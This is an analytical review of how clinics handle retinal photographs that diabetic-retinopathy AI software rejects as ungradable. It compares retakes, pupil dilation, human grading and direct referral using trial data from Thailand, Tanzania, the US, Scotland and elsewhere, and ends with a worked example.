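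MIT Technology Review reported that Google's team was considering other changes, including training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to cope better with imperfect images. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, told the magazine that an AI system should fit into a process where people discuss uncertainty instead of simply rejecting it. IDx-DR also refuses to grade poor photographs, so he was probably talking about what the clinic does after the AI rejects an image.

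### The trial's results

The fieldwork ran alongside a trial of the software's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which covered nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its result and a referral recommendation on the spot, and regional retina specialists reviewed every image as a safeguard.

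The clinics referred 2,412 of the 7,651 patients in the analysis (31.5%) for retinopathy, swelling at the macula, ungradable images or poor performance on a vision test. Because the total combines all four reasons, it gives only an upper limit on how many people were referred because of a bad photograph. The change of protocol makes the figure harder to interpret, because it altered the rule for ungradable images. Lighting also varied between clinics, so an average across the nine sites could hide large differences.

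The trial defined vision-threatening retinopathy as severe or proliferative disease or swelling at the macula. The software detected 91.4% of these cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who over-read the images. Specificity was about 95% for both.

If regional specialists miss 15% of serious disease across all the photographs, they probably miss more in those the software found too poor to grade. Having the medical records under the new protocol will help, but specialists can still wrongly decide that a patient needs no referral.

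The trial excluded some of the patients for whom rejecting poor images matters most: people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all, and people with other eye diseases that already needed a referral. A clinic that screens everyone should expect more patients without gradable images than the trial had.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) list several supposed advantages of the AI that had not been demonstrated. These include that software judges ungradable images more objectively than busy staff do, and that patients are more likely to attend a referral if they hear about it immediately. They also point out that more screening and better attendance achieve little if no specialist is available to see the patients.

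Very few of the patients referred to a doctor in Thailand went to see one, according to Rajavithi Hospital. The registration gives no number and does not separate people with ungradable images from people with disease. But if attendance was that low, the original rule looked cautious while doing little to protect patients with bad photographs.

Neither team measured whether rejecting a photograph led to anyone losing their sight. That would have required examining those patients' eyes months later and comparing them with similar patients screened the old way. The fieldwork is good evidence of how strict image-quality rules can disrupt a clinic, and the trial is good evidence of the software's accuracy, but the effect on patients' vision is unknown.

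### Later use in Thailand

Rajavithi Hospital's next trial added a system for tracking referrals. It ran at Uthai Hospital in Ayutthaya province from January to August 2022, according to the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2021). Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025) published the results. The clinic used the AI and the manual system in alternate weeks. Patients in the AI weeks also got automatic text reminders before their appointments.

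The systematic review *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of ungradable images in the trial at 58.3%, nearly three times the rate from the first deployment. The clinic used no pupil-widening drops from January to March and introduced them in April, perhaps because so many photographs were failing. The review gives a single figure for the whole trial, so it doesn't show how much the drops helped. It also doesn't give the number of images behind the percentage. The figure is so far above other results for Google's software that it may describe only some of the photographs.

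At Uthai, an ungradable image was again grounds for referral, but attendance was far better than in the first trial. In the AI weeks, 89.1% of referred patients attended. For the manual weeks, Leigh and colleagues give 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another. They say the difference is not statistically significant, but either gap would be significant in groups of the size they list (129 and 175 patients), so their test probably used a smaller group. They also rate the trial at serious risk of bias, partly because the reminders could explain the improvement. Even in the manual weeks, attendance was much better than "very few", which suggests that local referral arrangements matter at least as much as the AI.

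Rajavithi Hospital then planned a much larger study, with 34,500 patients in 13 health districts, to start in October 2022. The registry entry for *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* lists the study's status as unknown.

In October 2024 Google licensed its model to Perceptra, a Thai health-technology company, which still had to seek local regulatory approval. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* also describes plans for Perceptra to work with the health ministry in public hospitals. Four months later, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Jackie Wang, 2025) gave a target of about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years, an average of 100,000 a year. Wang puts the number of people with diabetes in the country at 6 million. Neither announcement includes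 a rejection rate or a plan for patients whose photographs the software cannot grade.

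## What disease do ungradable images hide, and what happens to the patients who are referred?

Thailand's original rule sent everyone with an ungradable photograph to a specialist. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how many of these patients have eye disease and how many reach the specialist. Almost all the evidence on how many have eye disease comes from patients whose photographs human graders rejected.

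### Retinopathy at the next screening

*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues, 2012) used national records to follow people diagnosed with type 2 diabetes between January 2005 and May 2008. Of the 47,090 who attended screening, 3,567 had first photographs that graders could not read and no recorded slit-lamp result. Their average age was 72, compared with 61 for everyone screened. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable photographs again.

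These results are fairly reassuring. Among the 2,554 people whose first photographs were unreadable but whose next ones were readable, 13.9% had retinopathy, compared with 19.3% of people whose first photographs were readable. Most of these cases were probably mild, because only one in ten cases among people with readable first photographs was severe enough to refer.

The share of people with retinopathy is uncertain because 1,013 people still had no readable photograph. If all of them had the disease, the share would be 38% instead of 10%. They presumably had some of the cloudiest eyes in the programme. Scotland examines such patients with a slit lamp, but at the time staff did not routinely enter the results in the central database.

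Everyone in the study was also newly diagnosed with diabetes, and only 1.9% of those with readable photographs had referable disease. A clinic whose patients have had diabetes for 15 years should expect more disease among those with unreadable photographs.

Figures from the US Indian Health Service give a rough idea of how much more disease to expect among patients with ungradable photographs. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* covers 53,998 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, 7,414 of whom had ungradable photographs. Among patients with readable photographs, sight-threatening retinopathy affected 1.3% of those diagnosed with diabetes within the past year and 9.3% of those who had had it for more than ten years. Half the patients with ungradable photographs had had diabetes for more than ten years, compared with about a third of the others. If they had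 the same rates of disease as other patients who had had diabetes for equally long, 5.7% of them would have sight-threatening retinopathy, somewhat more than the 4.2% of patients with readable photographs who have it.

### What eye doctors found

A second photograph can only show whether the patient has retinopathy, while a full examination also detects other eye diseases, including any cataract that spoiled the first photograph. Bonilla-Escobar, Eibel and colleagues (2024), in *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh*, looked up what happened after 7,733 screenings, mostly in primary care. Two ophthalmologists read the photographs, one per eye, and could not read at least one eye in 938 screenings. The programme recommended an eye examination after each of these.

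Records showed that 317 patients were examined within a year. Of these, 36% had a cataract and 13% had glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Another 36% had normal eyes. According to the paper's results, 12.6% had vision-threatening retinopathy, defined as moderate or worse disease or swelling at the macula. The discussion section gives 18.4%, but the individual diagnoses add up to 12.6%.

Vision-threatening retinopathy appeared in 6.3% of examinations with readable photographs, and it looks twice as common among patients whose photographs were unreadable. The estimate for unreadable photographs may be too high, because two-thirds of those patients had no recorded examination, and people whose sight was already blurry were probably more likely to attend one. If none of the patients without a recorded examination had vision-threatening retinopathy, the rate would be 4.3%.

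The evidence is stronger for proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. Eye doctors found it in 13 of the 317 patients. Even if none of the missing patients had it, the rate would be 1.4% among all ungradable results, twice the 0.7% among readable ones. Some of this gap may exist because a full examination can find new vessels that lie outside a single photograph. Advanced disease can also make an image ungradable by causing bleeding into the eye, which blocks the camera's view. Two of the 317 had such a bleed and one had a detached retina.

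Smaller studies also find many cataracts. In *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening*, set in a São Paulo shelter, a specialist could not grade 22 of 76 eyes, all because of cloudiness that suggested a cataract. None of the readable eyes had diabetic retinopathy, but most had some other abnormality. A referral can help such patients even if diabetes has not damaged their eyes.

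### Why software's rejects may be different

These percentages do not carry over directly to photographs that an AI rejects, and the error could go either way.

Software that is stricter than human graders, as SELENA+ was in the Pilbara, rejects some readable photographs. These mostly show healthy eyes, so they lower the share of rejected photographs that come from diseased eyes. Working without pupil-widening drops also lowers that share, because many rejected photographs then come from people who simply have small pupils. Scottish staff used drops where necessary, so their ungradable photographs came from eyes that drops had not helped.

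A human grader can report disease that is visible in a poor photograph. Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues counted a photograph as gradable if it was too poor to rule out retinopathy but still showed something abnormal, which kept visibly diseased eyes out of the ungradable group. A separate quality check like IDx-DR's has no such exception, so it rejects a blurred photograph even when a haemorrhage is obvious.

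Patients whose images an AI rejects could therefore be healthier or sicker than the Scottish and Pittsburgh patients. To find out, researchers would have to give full eye examinations to everyone the software rejected, including those who would not have come back on their own. There is very little evidence from AI programmes so far. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an Australian programme in which 9 of the 28 people referred had ungradable images. The researchers learned the diagnoses of only a few of the people referred, whether for retinopathy or an ungradable image. Two had referable retinopathy, one had a cataract and three had nothing wrong.

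### The Tanzanian trial

Finding disease helps only if the patient then goes to the eye clinic. The best evidence that AI screening can improve attendance comes from a randomised trial in Tanzania of 2,378 people attending diabetic eye screening across 24 hospitals. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced the results in October 2026 in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*. Among those with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard screening group. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days to do so in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

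*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) set out the study design in advance. Everyone got pupil-widening drops, and a trained photographer took two pictures of each eye. In the AI group, SELENA+ graded the pictures immediately, and a member of the screening team explained the result face to face. This counselling covered what retinopathy is, that it can cause sight loss, that safe treatments exist, and how the referral works. In the standard group, trainee ophthalmologists graded the pictures later, and patients received the result by phone, typically after two to four weeks, with counselling from the same script.

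The protocol counts an ungradable image as "true referable" disease, in line with Tanzania's national guidelines. If the final analysis followed the protocol, the headline percentages combine people who had retinopathy with people who had ungradable images. Neither LSHTM nor the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports attendance separately for the two groups.

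The rule also depends on who rejected the photograph. British graders, working from the images alone, decided which patients had true referable disease. If SELENA+ rejected a photograph that the British graders could read and found healthy, the patient might well have gone to the hospital but would not appear in the headline result. The protocol includes a separate count of patients who attended unnecessarily, which a programme would need to judge the burden of a strict image-quality check.

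I would not credit the whole difference in attendance to speed, because the two groups differed in several ways. Face-to-face counselling may be more persuasive than a phone call. The AI may also have caught disease that the trainees missed, and patients whose disease went unnoticed got no referral and had little reason to attend. This could help explain why attendance in the standard group was so far below the 42% found in an earlier evaluation of the Kilimanjaro programme, which counted only people whom staff had referred. The eight weeks were also counted from screening, so a patient phoned in week four had only four weeks left to attend.

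Almost two-thirds of people with referable disease in the AI group still didn't attend within eight weeks.

### What an immediate result adds

A trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of timing better. According to the meta-analysis by Leigh and colleagues, AI assessed every participant, and the researchers randomised those with referable disease to get their results immediately or after three to five days. Attendance was 51.5% with immediate results and 39.6% with delayed results. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that a delay of a few days can reduce attendance. The trial excluded people with ungradable images.

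Across six studies, Leigh and colleagues found that people were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening as after the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate the certainty of this evidence as low because the results varied widely and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Most of the studies also combined AI screening with other measures, such as reminders or phone calls to book the appointment, so the AI may not account for the whole increase.

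The review does not report attendance separately for people with ungradable images. Of its six studies, one had no such images, two excluded them, and three counted them as referable. In those three, between 29% and 58% of images were ungradable, so many of the people referred must have had a bad photograph and no diagnosis. Attendance was higher with AI in all three, so rapid referral may help these patients too, but people with diagnosed disease could account for the whole improvement.

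An earlier meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025), does not fill the gap. It also reported 1.89, but as an odds ratio, which is a different measure. Of its 20,108 patients, 17,590 came from a single US study that measured whether people had their routine screening, not whether they kept an appointment after a referral. It does not analyze ungradable images either.

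Deferral probably reduces the benefit of an immediate result, though none of the trials in these reviews tested this. If the clinic refers the patient on the spot, staff can still explain the referral and book the appointment, but they cannot tell the patient that the photograph shows disease. If the clinic sends the photograph to a remote grader, the patient may get a diagnosis, but only after a wait about as long as the one in the Rwandan trial, or longer.

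A trial in young Americans with diabetes shows how much patients' follow-up might depend on what they are told. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports that 16 of the 25 participants (64%) who received an AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease saw an eye doctor within six months, compared with 22% of the control group, where staff referred everyone for a routine eye examination. The groups were small, and everyone in the first had a positive result. Still, telling patients to see an eye doctor because their photograph couldn't be read seems closer to the control group's routine referral than to a diagnosis.

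### Attendance after an ungradable result

The Pittsburgh study is the only one here that separately reports attendance after an ungradable result. Within six months, 24.7% of patients with an ungradable result had seen an ophthalmologist, compared with 42.2% of those with vision-threatening retinopathy. Among those who went, the median wait after the report was 69 days for the ungradable group and 46.5 days for the retinopathy group. These differences are what one would expect if a diagnosis motivates people to go.

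Attendance was low even though the programme reports phoning patients with a positive or ungradable result at least three times, leaving voicemails and sending a letter. Some patients may have seen eye doctors whose records never reached the researchers, so true attendance was probably higher in both groups. This would not explain the gap between the groups unless patients with unreadable photographs were especially likely to go elsewhere.

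Human ophthalmologists read these photographs, and patients did not get the result on a screen in the clinic. An AI that rejects a photograph immediately might do better because staff can book the appointment before the patient leaves. It might do worse if patients take the rejection as a fault in the machine rather than a reason to worry about their eyes.

Other programmes report only combined figures for retinopathy and ungradable images. In Punjab, Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) screened 390 people aged 60 or over with AI and referred 159 of them for one or the other (*Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*). When the team phoned a month later, only 23 of the 159 (14.5%) had attended their referral. The COVID-19 pandemic kept many people away from hospitals during the study, so attendance should be higher in normal times.

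Staff at a programme in the Bronx advised patients with an indeterminate result to follow up as if they had severe disease (Dahlan, Suman and colleagues, 2023, *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging*). The paper does not say how many of them did. Across all 2,251 patients, including those with healthy photographs, 35% saw one of the health system's ophthalmologists within a year. Patients with more severe retinopathy were more likely to go, as in Pittsburgh.

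### How strong is the evidence for each harm?

Delayed treatment may be the most serious harm. There is good evidence that many patients wait a long time for an examination or never have one, and moderate evidence that some of them need treatment. In Pittsburgh, 621 ungradable results were not followed by a recorded examination within a year. If vision-threatening retinopathy was as common among those patients as among the ones who were examined, about 78 of them had it and did not know. The real number is probably lower, since people with symptoms have more reason to get examined. None of these studies measured how much sight patients lost because of the delay.

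The evidence for false reassurance is much weaker. A patient might hear "no result" as "nothing wrong", particularly if their sight is good. In the Australian programme, the most common reason patients gave for not seeing an eye doctor was that they had forgotten the advice to go. This suggests that the advice did not sound urgent, but the researchers did not ask patients what they thought their result meant, and the answers came from people referred for several reasons. Rejecting poor photographs also prevents a more direct kind of false reassurance, in which software clears eyes whose photographs a human grader could not read, as happened in Dominica.

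There is reasonably good evidence that distance and cost deter patients from attending referrals. Schofield, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia*, followed 289 patients whose photographs suggested retinopathy. Of those who lived within 25 miles of the university's eye institute, 60% had a full examination, compared with 43% of those who lived further away. These patients had been told that they might have an eye disease, so distance may deter people even more if their photographs were merely unreadable. In Punjab, patients and health workers also named transport and money as obstacles. None of these studies measured the fares and lost wages of patients with ungradable photographs, although the Thai fieldwork described that burden.

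Anxiety has the least evidence behind it. Beede mentions it among the burdens that Thailand's change of protocol reduced, but gives no measurements. A patient might worry for two months about a photograph that failed because of a small pupil, or might forget about it, as several Australians did.

There is strong evidence that ungradable photographs account for a large share of referrals. *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program* reports that 54.9% of all referrals in a US programme with human graders came from patients with at least one eye that the grader could not assess. In Pittsburgh the share was 38%. Poor attendance keeps the number of visits down, but within six months eye doctors in Pittsburgh had still seen more patients because of ungradable photographs (210) than because of vision-threatening retinopathy (182). It is unknown whether these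 extra visits made patients with serious disease wait longer. The risk of longer waits is greatest where specialists are scarce, and a campaign to raise attendance would increase it.

### Who is deferred most often?

Older patients are more likely to have ungradable photographs. In the Indian Health Service programme, the share of patients with ungradable photographs rose from 6.8% under the age of 50 to 31.8% at 70 and over. In West Virginia, specialists could read both eyes in 75.6% of patients under 50 and 63.9% of those aged 65 or over. The AI studies from India and Germany found the same pattern.

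Older patients seem somewhat more likely to keep their appointments, which partly offsets the other effects of age. In Pittsburgh, the odds of attending were 77% higher for people aged 66 to 75 than for those aged 18 to 45, after adjustment for other factors. Attendance also rose with age in the Bronx. This helps little in places like rural Punjab, where hardly any of the older people referred went to the hospital.

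The evidence on poverty is weaker. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* describes volunteers in a large British health study, most of whom did not have diabetes. Those with an ungradable photograph or retinal scan in at least one eye were older, lived in more deprived areas, and were more often male and more often from non-White backgrounds. They also had more illnesses and took more medication. Because these characteristics tend to occur together, the comparison cannot show whether poverty itself makes an ungradable image more likely.

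Whether a photograph can be graded may depend as much on the clinic as on the patient. In the Indian Health Service, 21% of patients east of the Mississippi had ungradable photographs, compared with 13% in the Southwest. The eastern sites were newer and smaller, and their photographers were less experienced. If poorer areas get the older cameras and the newest staff, their patients will have more ungradable photographs even if their eyes are no different.

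Poorer patients may find it harder to act on a referral. In Pittsburgh, 12 of 195 patients (6%) referred from federally funded community health centres, which serve many people on low incomes, had a recorded visit within six months, compared with 36% of those referred from the university's own clinics. Some of this gap is probably an artefact, because the researchers relied on the university's records and would have missed more visits by the health centres' patients. The study found no clear link between attendance and neighbourhood poverty or type of insurance.

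It is also unclear whether attendance differs by race. Neither the Pittsburgh nor the Bronx study found a significant difference after adjusting for other factors. In the trial of young Americans, those who did not attend after a positive result were more often Black and more often on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, but with only 25 people this could easily be chance.

Eye colour could affect the photographs because dark irises tend to respond more slowly to pupil-widening drops and darker retinas reflect less of the camera's flash. But these studies record ethnicity at most, which is a crude substitute for iris or retinal colour. The UK Biobank result is consistent with photographs failing more often in people with darker eyes, but differences in health, age or deprivation could also explain it. A screening programme could find out cheaply by recording iris colour,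 pupil size and age each time the software accepts or rejects a photograph.

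## Should the clinic retake the photograph, ask a human grader or refer the patient?

When software rejects a photograph, clinic staff can retake it, widen the patient's pupils with drops and try again, send the photograph to a human grader, or refer the patient to an eye specialist. They can also use software that grades photographs despite their poor quality. Most programmes combine several of these options, so the order in which staff try them also matters.

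In Thailand, a hospital visit costs nearly five times as much as having a retina specialist read the photographs, based on prices in *Cost-Utility Analysis of Deep Learning and Trained Human Graders* (Srisubat, Kittrongsiri and colleagues, 2023). Pupil-widening drops cost 73 baht per patient (about $2.30), and the specialist's reading costs 112 baht ($3.50). A visit to a large hospital costs 310 baht, and the patient spends another 213 baht on travel and food, for a total of about $16 before any lost earnings.

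### Taking another photograph

A retake takes a minute or two of staff time, and it works best when the software shows the operator what went wrong. Percentages reported by Abràmoff and colleagues imply that about 322 of the 852 participants in the 2018 trial of IDx-DR had no gradable result from the first set of photographs. One or two more attempts without dilating drops produced gradable photographs for about 96 of them, or 30%.

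Stanford University's screening programme relied on retakes alone. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes how medical assistants sat patients in a dark room for two minutes with their eyes closed and repeated the photographs up to four times if the IDx-DR software rejected them. The software still gave no result at 446 of 1,222 visits (36.5%). More training for the assistants helped, raising the share of visits with a result from about 63% to just over 70% in the second year, but nearly three in ten visits still ended without one.

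Feedback could matter even more for handheld cameras, which screeners in India have carried from house to house. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a small model meant to check image quality and prompt the operator to retake poor photographs. The model agreed with ophthalmologists (kappa 0.58 to 0.69, depending on how strict the researchers made it) about as well as two ophthalmologists agreed with each other (0.59). The researchers tested it on stored photographs, so it is not yet known whether the prompts lead operators to take better ones.

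### Widening the pupils only when necessary

The IDx-DR trial used reflex dilation, meaning that participants received pupil-dilating drops only after three failed attempts. About 226 participants reached this stage, and 193 of them got a result after the drops, 161 on the first attempt. This brought the share of participants with a result to 96.1%.

Drops therefore produced a result for about 85% of the patients for whom retakes had not worked. The share is probably somewhat lower in ordinary clinics, because the trial excluded people who reported blurred vision or lasting vision loss. But Stanford used the same software and camera model without drops and got a result at only 63.5% of visits.

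Giving everyone dilating drops may gain little over giving them only when necessary. *The scanning CONfoCal Ophthalmoscopy foR DIAbetic eye screening (CONCORDIA) study paper 2* found no significant difference between the two approaches in the share of eyes with unreadable images. But the patients who got drops only when necessary were also photographed with a newer type of camera, which may have made up for some pupils being undilated.

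Pupil-dilating drops take time to work, can be uncomfortable and make it harder to drive home. According to *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, 9.4% of people in one study declined screening because of the wait and the discomfort. Diabetes can also damage the nerves that widen the pupil, so the drops work less well in some of the patients who need them most.

Whether staff are allowed to give dilating drops may matter more than any of this. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say only eye care providers can give them in the US, partly because of the risk to people prone to glaucoma. That seems too sweeping, since the IDx-DR trial used drops in ten primary care offices. The company behind the paper also sells a product that rarely needs them. Still, Dow and colleagues also list professional rules, side effects and staffing as reasons a screening site might not use drops.

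### Asking a human grader

At Stanford, a retina specialist read nearly all the photographs that IDx-DR had rejected and could interpret 88.1% of them. When three specialists had to reach a consensus on a subset, the figure was 77.7%. Adding human review raised the share of all visits with a diagnosis from 63.5% to either 91.6% or 95.6%. The paper reports both totals, which roughly match the consensus rate and the single-specialist rate, respectively.

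One reason for the large gain is that a human, unlike IDx-DR, can use the other three photographs when one is bad.

Human graders can miss disease even in photographs they can read. On photographs that the AI had accepted, the Stanford specialists caught 69.5% of the more-than-mild retinopathy that a full examination found, with a margin of error from 51% to 88%. In the German study by Poschkamp and colleagues, an ophthalmologist reading photographs taken without dilating the pupils caught 78%. Graders probably do worse on photographs that software has rejected. But the disease they miss may be fairly mild. Stanford's researchers examined five cases that the specialists had missed and the AI had caught, and four showed only tiny bulges in the blood vessels or small bleeds.

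Scotland built its screening programme around human review before deep learning. *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010) describes software that checks whether enough small vessels are visible near the macula, then looks for the small red dots that are an early sign of retinopathy. If a patient's photographs are too poor or contain red dots, they go to human graders. The software doesn't have to interpret poor photographs, and no patient is sent to hospital based on the software's result alone.

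In an audit of 33,535 patients in Glasgow and Fife, the software sent to human graders 1,824 of the 1,827 patients whom graders had classed as ungradable, and all 193 with proliferative retinopathy. It would have reduced the graders' workload by 36%. The reduction would have been larger if the software had not also sent them just over half of all the patients, who turned out to need only routine screening. In an earlier Scottish study the workload fell by 46%, which the researchers valued at £200,000 a year for 160,000 people with diabetes, or £1.25 each.

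Scottish staff also try reflex dilation before they arrange a slit-lamp examination, according to *Design, recruitment, and baseline characteristics of the LENS trial*. In *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested a newer model on stored photographs from 179,944 patients. It too sends both ungradable and diseased eyes to human graders, who would have to review photographs from 44% of screening visits. It caught 98.5% of referable disease.

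The rest of the UK has human graders but no AI grading software. Hard-to-read pictures already go to a second human grader, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the committee did not recommend AI grading, though its latest evidence review concluded that some products were ready for testing in NHS services.

### Referring everyone directly

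The best argument for automatic referral is that nobody has seen the retina properly. In the IDx-DR trial, professional photographers took separate pictures of everyone, and these showed more-than-mild retinopathy in 10 of the 33 participants (30%) who never got an AI result, compared with 24% of the others. The group of 33 is small, and the trial deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports a lower figure for the US Indian Health Service, where at most 6.1% of the 799 patients who had an eye examination after an ungradable result were diagnosed with severe or proliferative retinopathy or swelling at the macula.

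Referring patients straight to a specialist avoids the risk that a tired grader will wrongly clear them, and the specialist's examination also finds cataracts and glaucoma. The rule is simple for a small practice to follow because it requires no contract with a reading service and no system for chasing late results.

However, most patients whose photographs the AI can't grade don't have disease that needs a specialist, and a human can read most of their photographs. At Stanford, one specialist's review would have cut the number of visits without any diagnosis from 446 to about 53. Specialist appointments were scarce there, and patients who were examined after a referral had waited a median of 52 days. Referring healthy people because small pupils spoiled their photographs makes people who are losing their sight wait longer.

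Joseph, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, used direct referral in five Australian general practices and endocrinology clinics. They screened 863 people without pupil-dilating drops. The AI could not grade 13.4% of images, slightly fewer than the human graders (15.6%). Staff referred the patients whose images the AI could not grade, along with everyone who had referable disease. The AI caught 84% of referable disease, and 86% of patients were highly satisfied. But most patients got an answer on the spot, so the satisfaction figure is little guide to how people felt when they had to travel because of a bad photograph.

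A clinic can reduce the strain by making these referrals less urgent. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography*, a study from Singapore, puts poor photographs in the same non-urgent category as moderate retinopathy. This is reasonable for most patients but risky for the few with proliferative disease. In Pittsburgh, eye doctors found proliferative disease in some patients whose photographs were ungradable.

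### Letting the AI grade anyway

RetCAD produces a disease score even for photographs whose quality it marks as too poor. Poschkamp and colleagues calculated what would happen to their 1,716 patients if a clinic used those scores, and compared this with sending everyone whose photographs IDx-DR rejected to an ophthalmologist. They also counted patients with no photograph as referrals.

| Method | Patients referred | Severe cases missed |
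|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, referring everyone without a result | 900 | 2 |
| RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | 369 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lowered threshold | 766 | 2 |
| Ophthalmologist reading the same photographs | 656 | 4 |

With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed as few severe cases as IDx-DR and referred 134 fewer people. The clinic now refers people for even slight signs of disease, rather than for poor photographs. Another clinic would have to set its own threshold, because the researchers fitted this one to their own patients.

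*Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* also gives some support to grading poor images. An algorithm was more accurate than human graders on ungradable photographs from eight types of camera. But outperforming humans on photographs they cannot read doesn't show that an algorithm is reliable, and the software in Dominica cleared patients whose photographs the human grader could not read.

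A safer compromise would be for the clinic to act on any disease the software finds in a poor photograph, but never to let the software clear a patient based on one. English graders already follow this rule, but none of these studies tried it with AI.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and the software rejects the photographs of 150. The clinic could refer all 150, ask a human grader first, or try retakes and eye drops before asking the grader. Every input below is an assumption, some better supported than others.

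| Assumed input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients among the 150 with referable disease | 20 (13%) | 12.6% in Pittsburgh |
| Rejected photographs a grader can read | 80% | 78% to 88% at Stanford |
| Disease a grader catches in those photographs | 75% | 70% at Stanford, 78% in Germany |
| Healthy patients a grader wrongly flags | 2% | 3% at Stanford, under 1% in Germany |
| Patients for whom retakes and drops produce a result | 80% | About 90% in the IDx-DR trial |
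| Disease the AI catches in those patients | 87.5% | 87% in the IDx-DR trial |
| Healthy patients the AI wrongly flags | 10% | 9% to 10% in the IDx-DR trial |
| Photographs a grader can read when drops have failed | 50% | A guess |
| Attendance when the photograph was unreadable | 25% | 25% in Pittsburgh |
| Attendance when the photograph showed disease | 40% | 42% in Pittsburgh |

The example also assumes that everyone accepts the drops and that disease is equally common in readable and unreadable photographs.

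If human graders review the 150 photographs first, they can read 120, including those of 16 patients with disease. They detect the disease in 12 of these patients and miss it in four. The clinic refers 44 people in total, including the 12 diagnosed patients, two healthy people flagged by mistake and the 30 people whose photographs nobody could read. Four of those 30 have disease. A specialist sees 40% of the 12 diagnosed patients and 25% of these four, or 5.8 people with disease on average.

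| | Refer everyone | Human review first | Retake, drops, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 150 | 44 | 41 |
| Visits to a specialist | 38 | 13 | 14 |
| Diseased patients seen | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Diseased patients lost | 15.0 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| – wrongly cleared | 0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| – referred but did not attend | 15.0 | 10.2 | 10.8 |

Retakes and drops followed by review work best, but the number of patients seen differs little between policies. All three policies lose at least 13 of the 20 diseased patients, mostly because people don't attend. A clinic that could raise attendance by half would gain more than by switching policy.

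The ranking depends mainly on whether a diagnosis makes people more likely to attend. If attendance were 25% whatever the reason for referral, referring everyone would find 5.0 diseased patients, retakes and drops would find 4.4, and human review would find 4.0. Human review finds more diseased patients than automatic referral only if more than 33% of diagnosed patients attend. For retakes and drops, the threshold is 29%. The Pittsburgh figures are well above both thresholds, but people with diagnosed disease may have gone because their eyesight was worse.

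The ranking also depends on the graders' accuracy. If they caught less than about 63% of the disease in rejected photographs, referring everyone would find more disease than human review, and Stanford's margin of error includes lower values. Disease prevalence does not affect the ranking, although every figure for diseased patients would fall by more than half if only 6% of the 150 patients had referable disease.

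### Does human review bring back the delay?

An immediate answer is one of AI's main advantages, and some patients lose it when a human has to review their images. The Rwandan trial suggests that a delay of even a few days can make people less likely to attend.

This objection could change the result of the example, because the 25% attendance rate comes from Pittsburgh, where patients did not get their results on the spot. Attendance might be higher if they did. At 29%, referring everyone would find as many diseased patients as human review. If immediate results helped as much as they did in Rwanda, attendance would reach about 32% and automatic referral would find more. Retakes and drops would still find more than either, because most of those patients get a diagnosis before they leave, so their attendance would rise in the same way.

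But in the example, the delay affects only 150 of the 1,000 patients. They would also have to wait if they were referred, and a week for a grader's opinion is short compared with the 52 days at Stanford. After grading, most of them don't need an appointment.

To keep the wait for a human grader from delaying treatment, staff could also book the specialist appointment on the day of screening and cancel it if the grader finds a healthy eye. People with disease would still be referred immediately, though some cancelled slots would go unused. Rejected photographs also need their own deadline. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening standards* (2026) allow 20 working days for a screening result, which is too slow for a programme whose main advantage is speed.

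### Is human review worth the money?

The cost-effectiveness studies hardly address this question. Srisubat and colleagues found that AI screening in Thailand would save society about $2.70 per patient over a lifetime compared with human graders, with slightly better health. But their model removes patients with ungradable photographs from the screening programme and assumes that AI and human graders reject the same share of photographs. The study therefore can't show whether retaking the photograph, asking a human grader or referring the patient is the best value.

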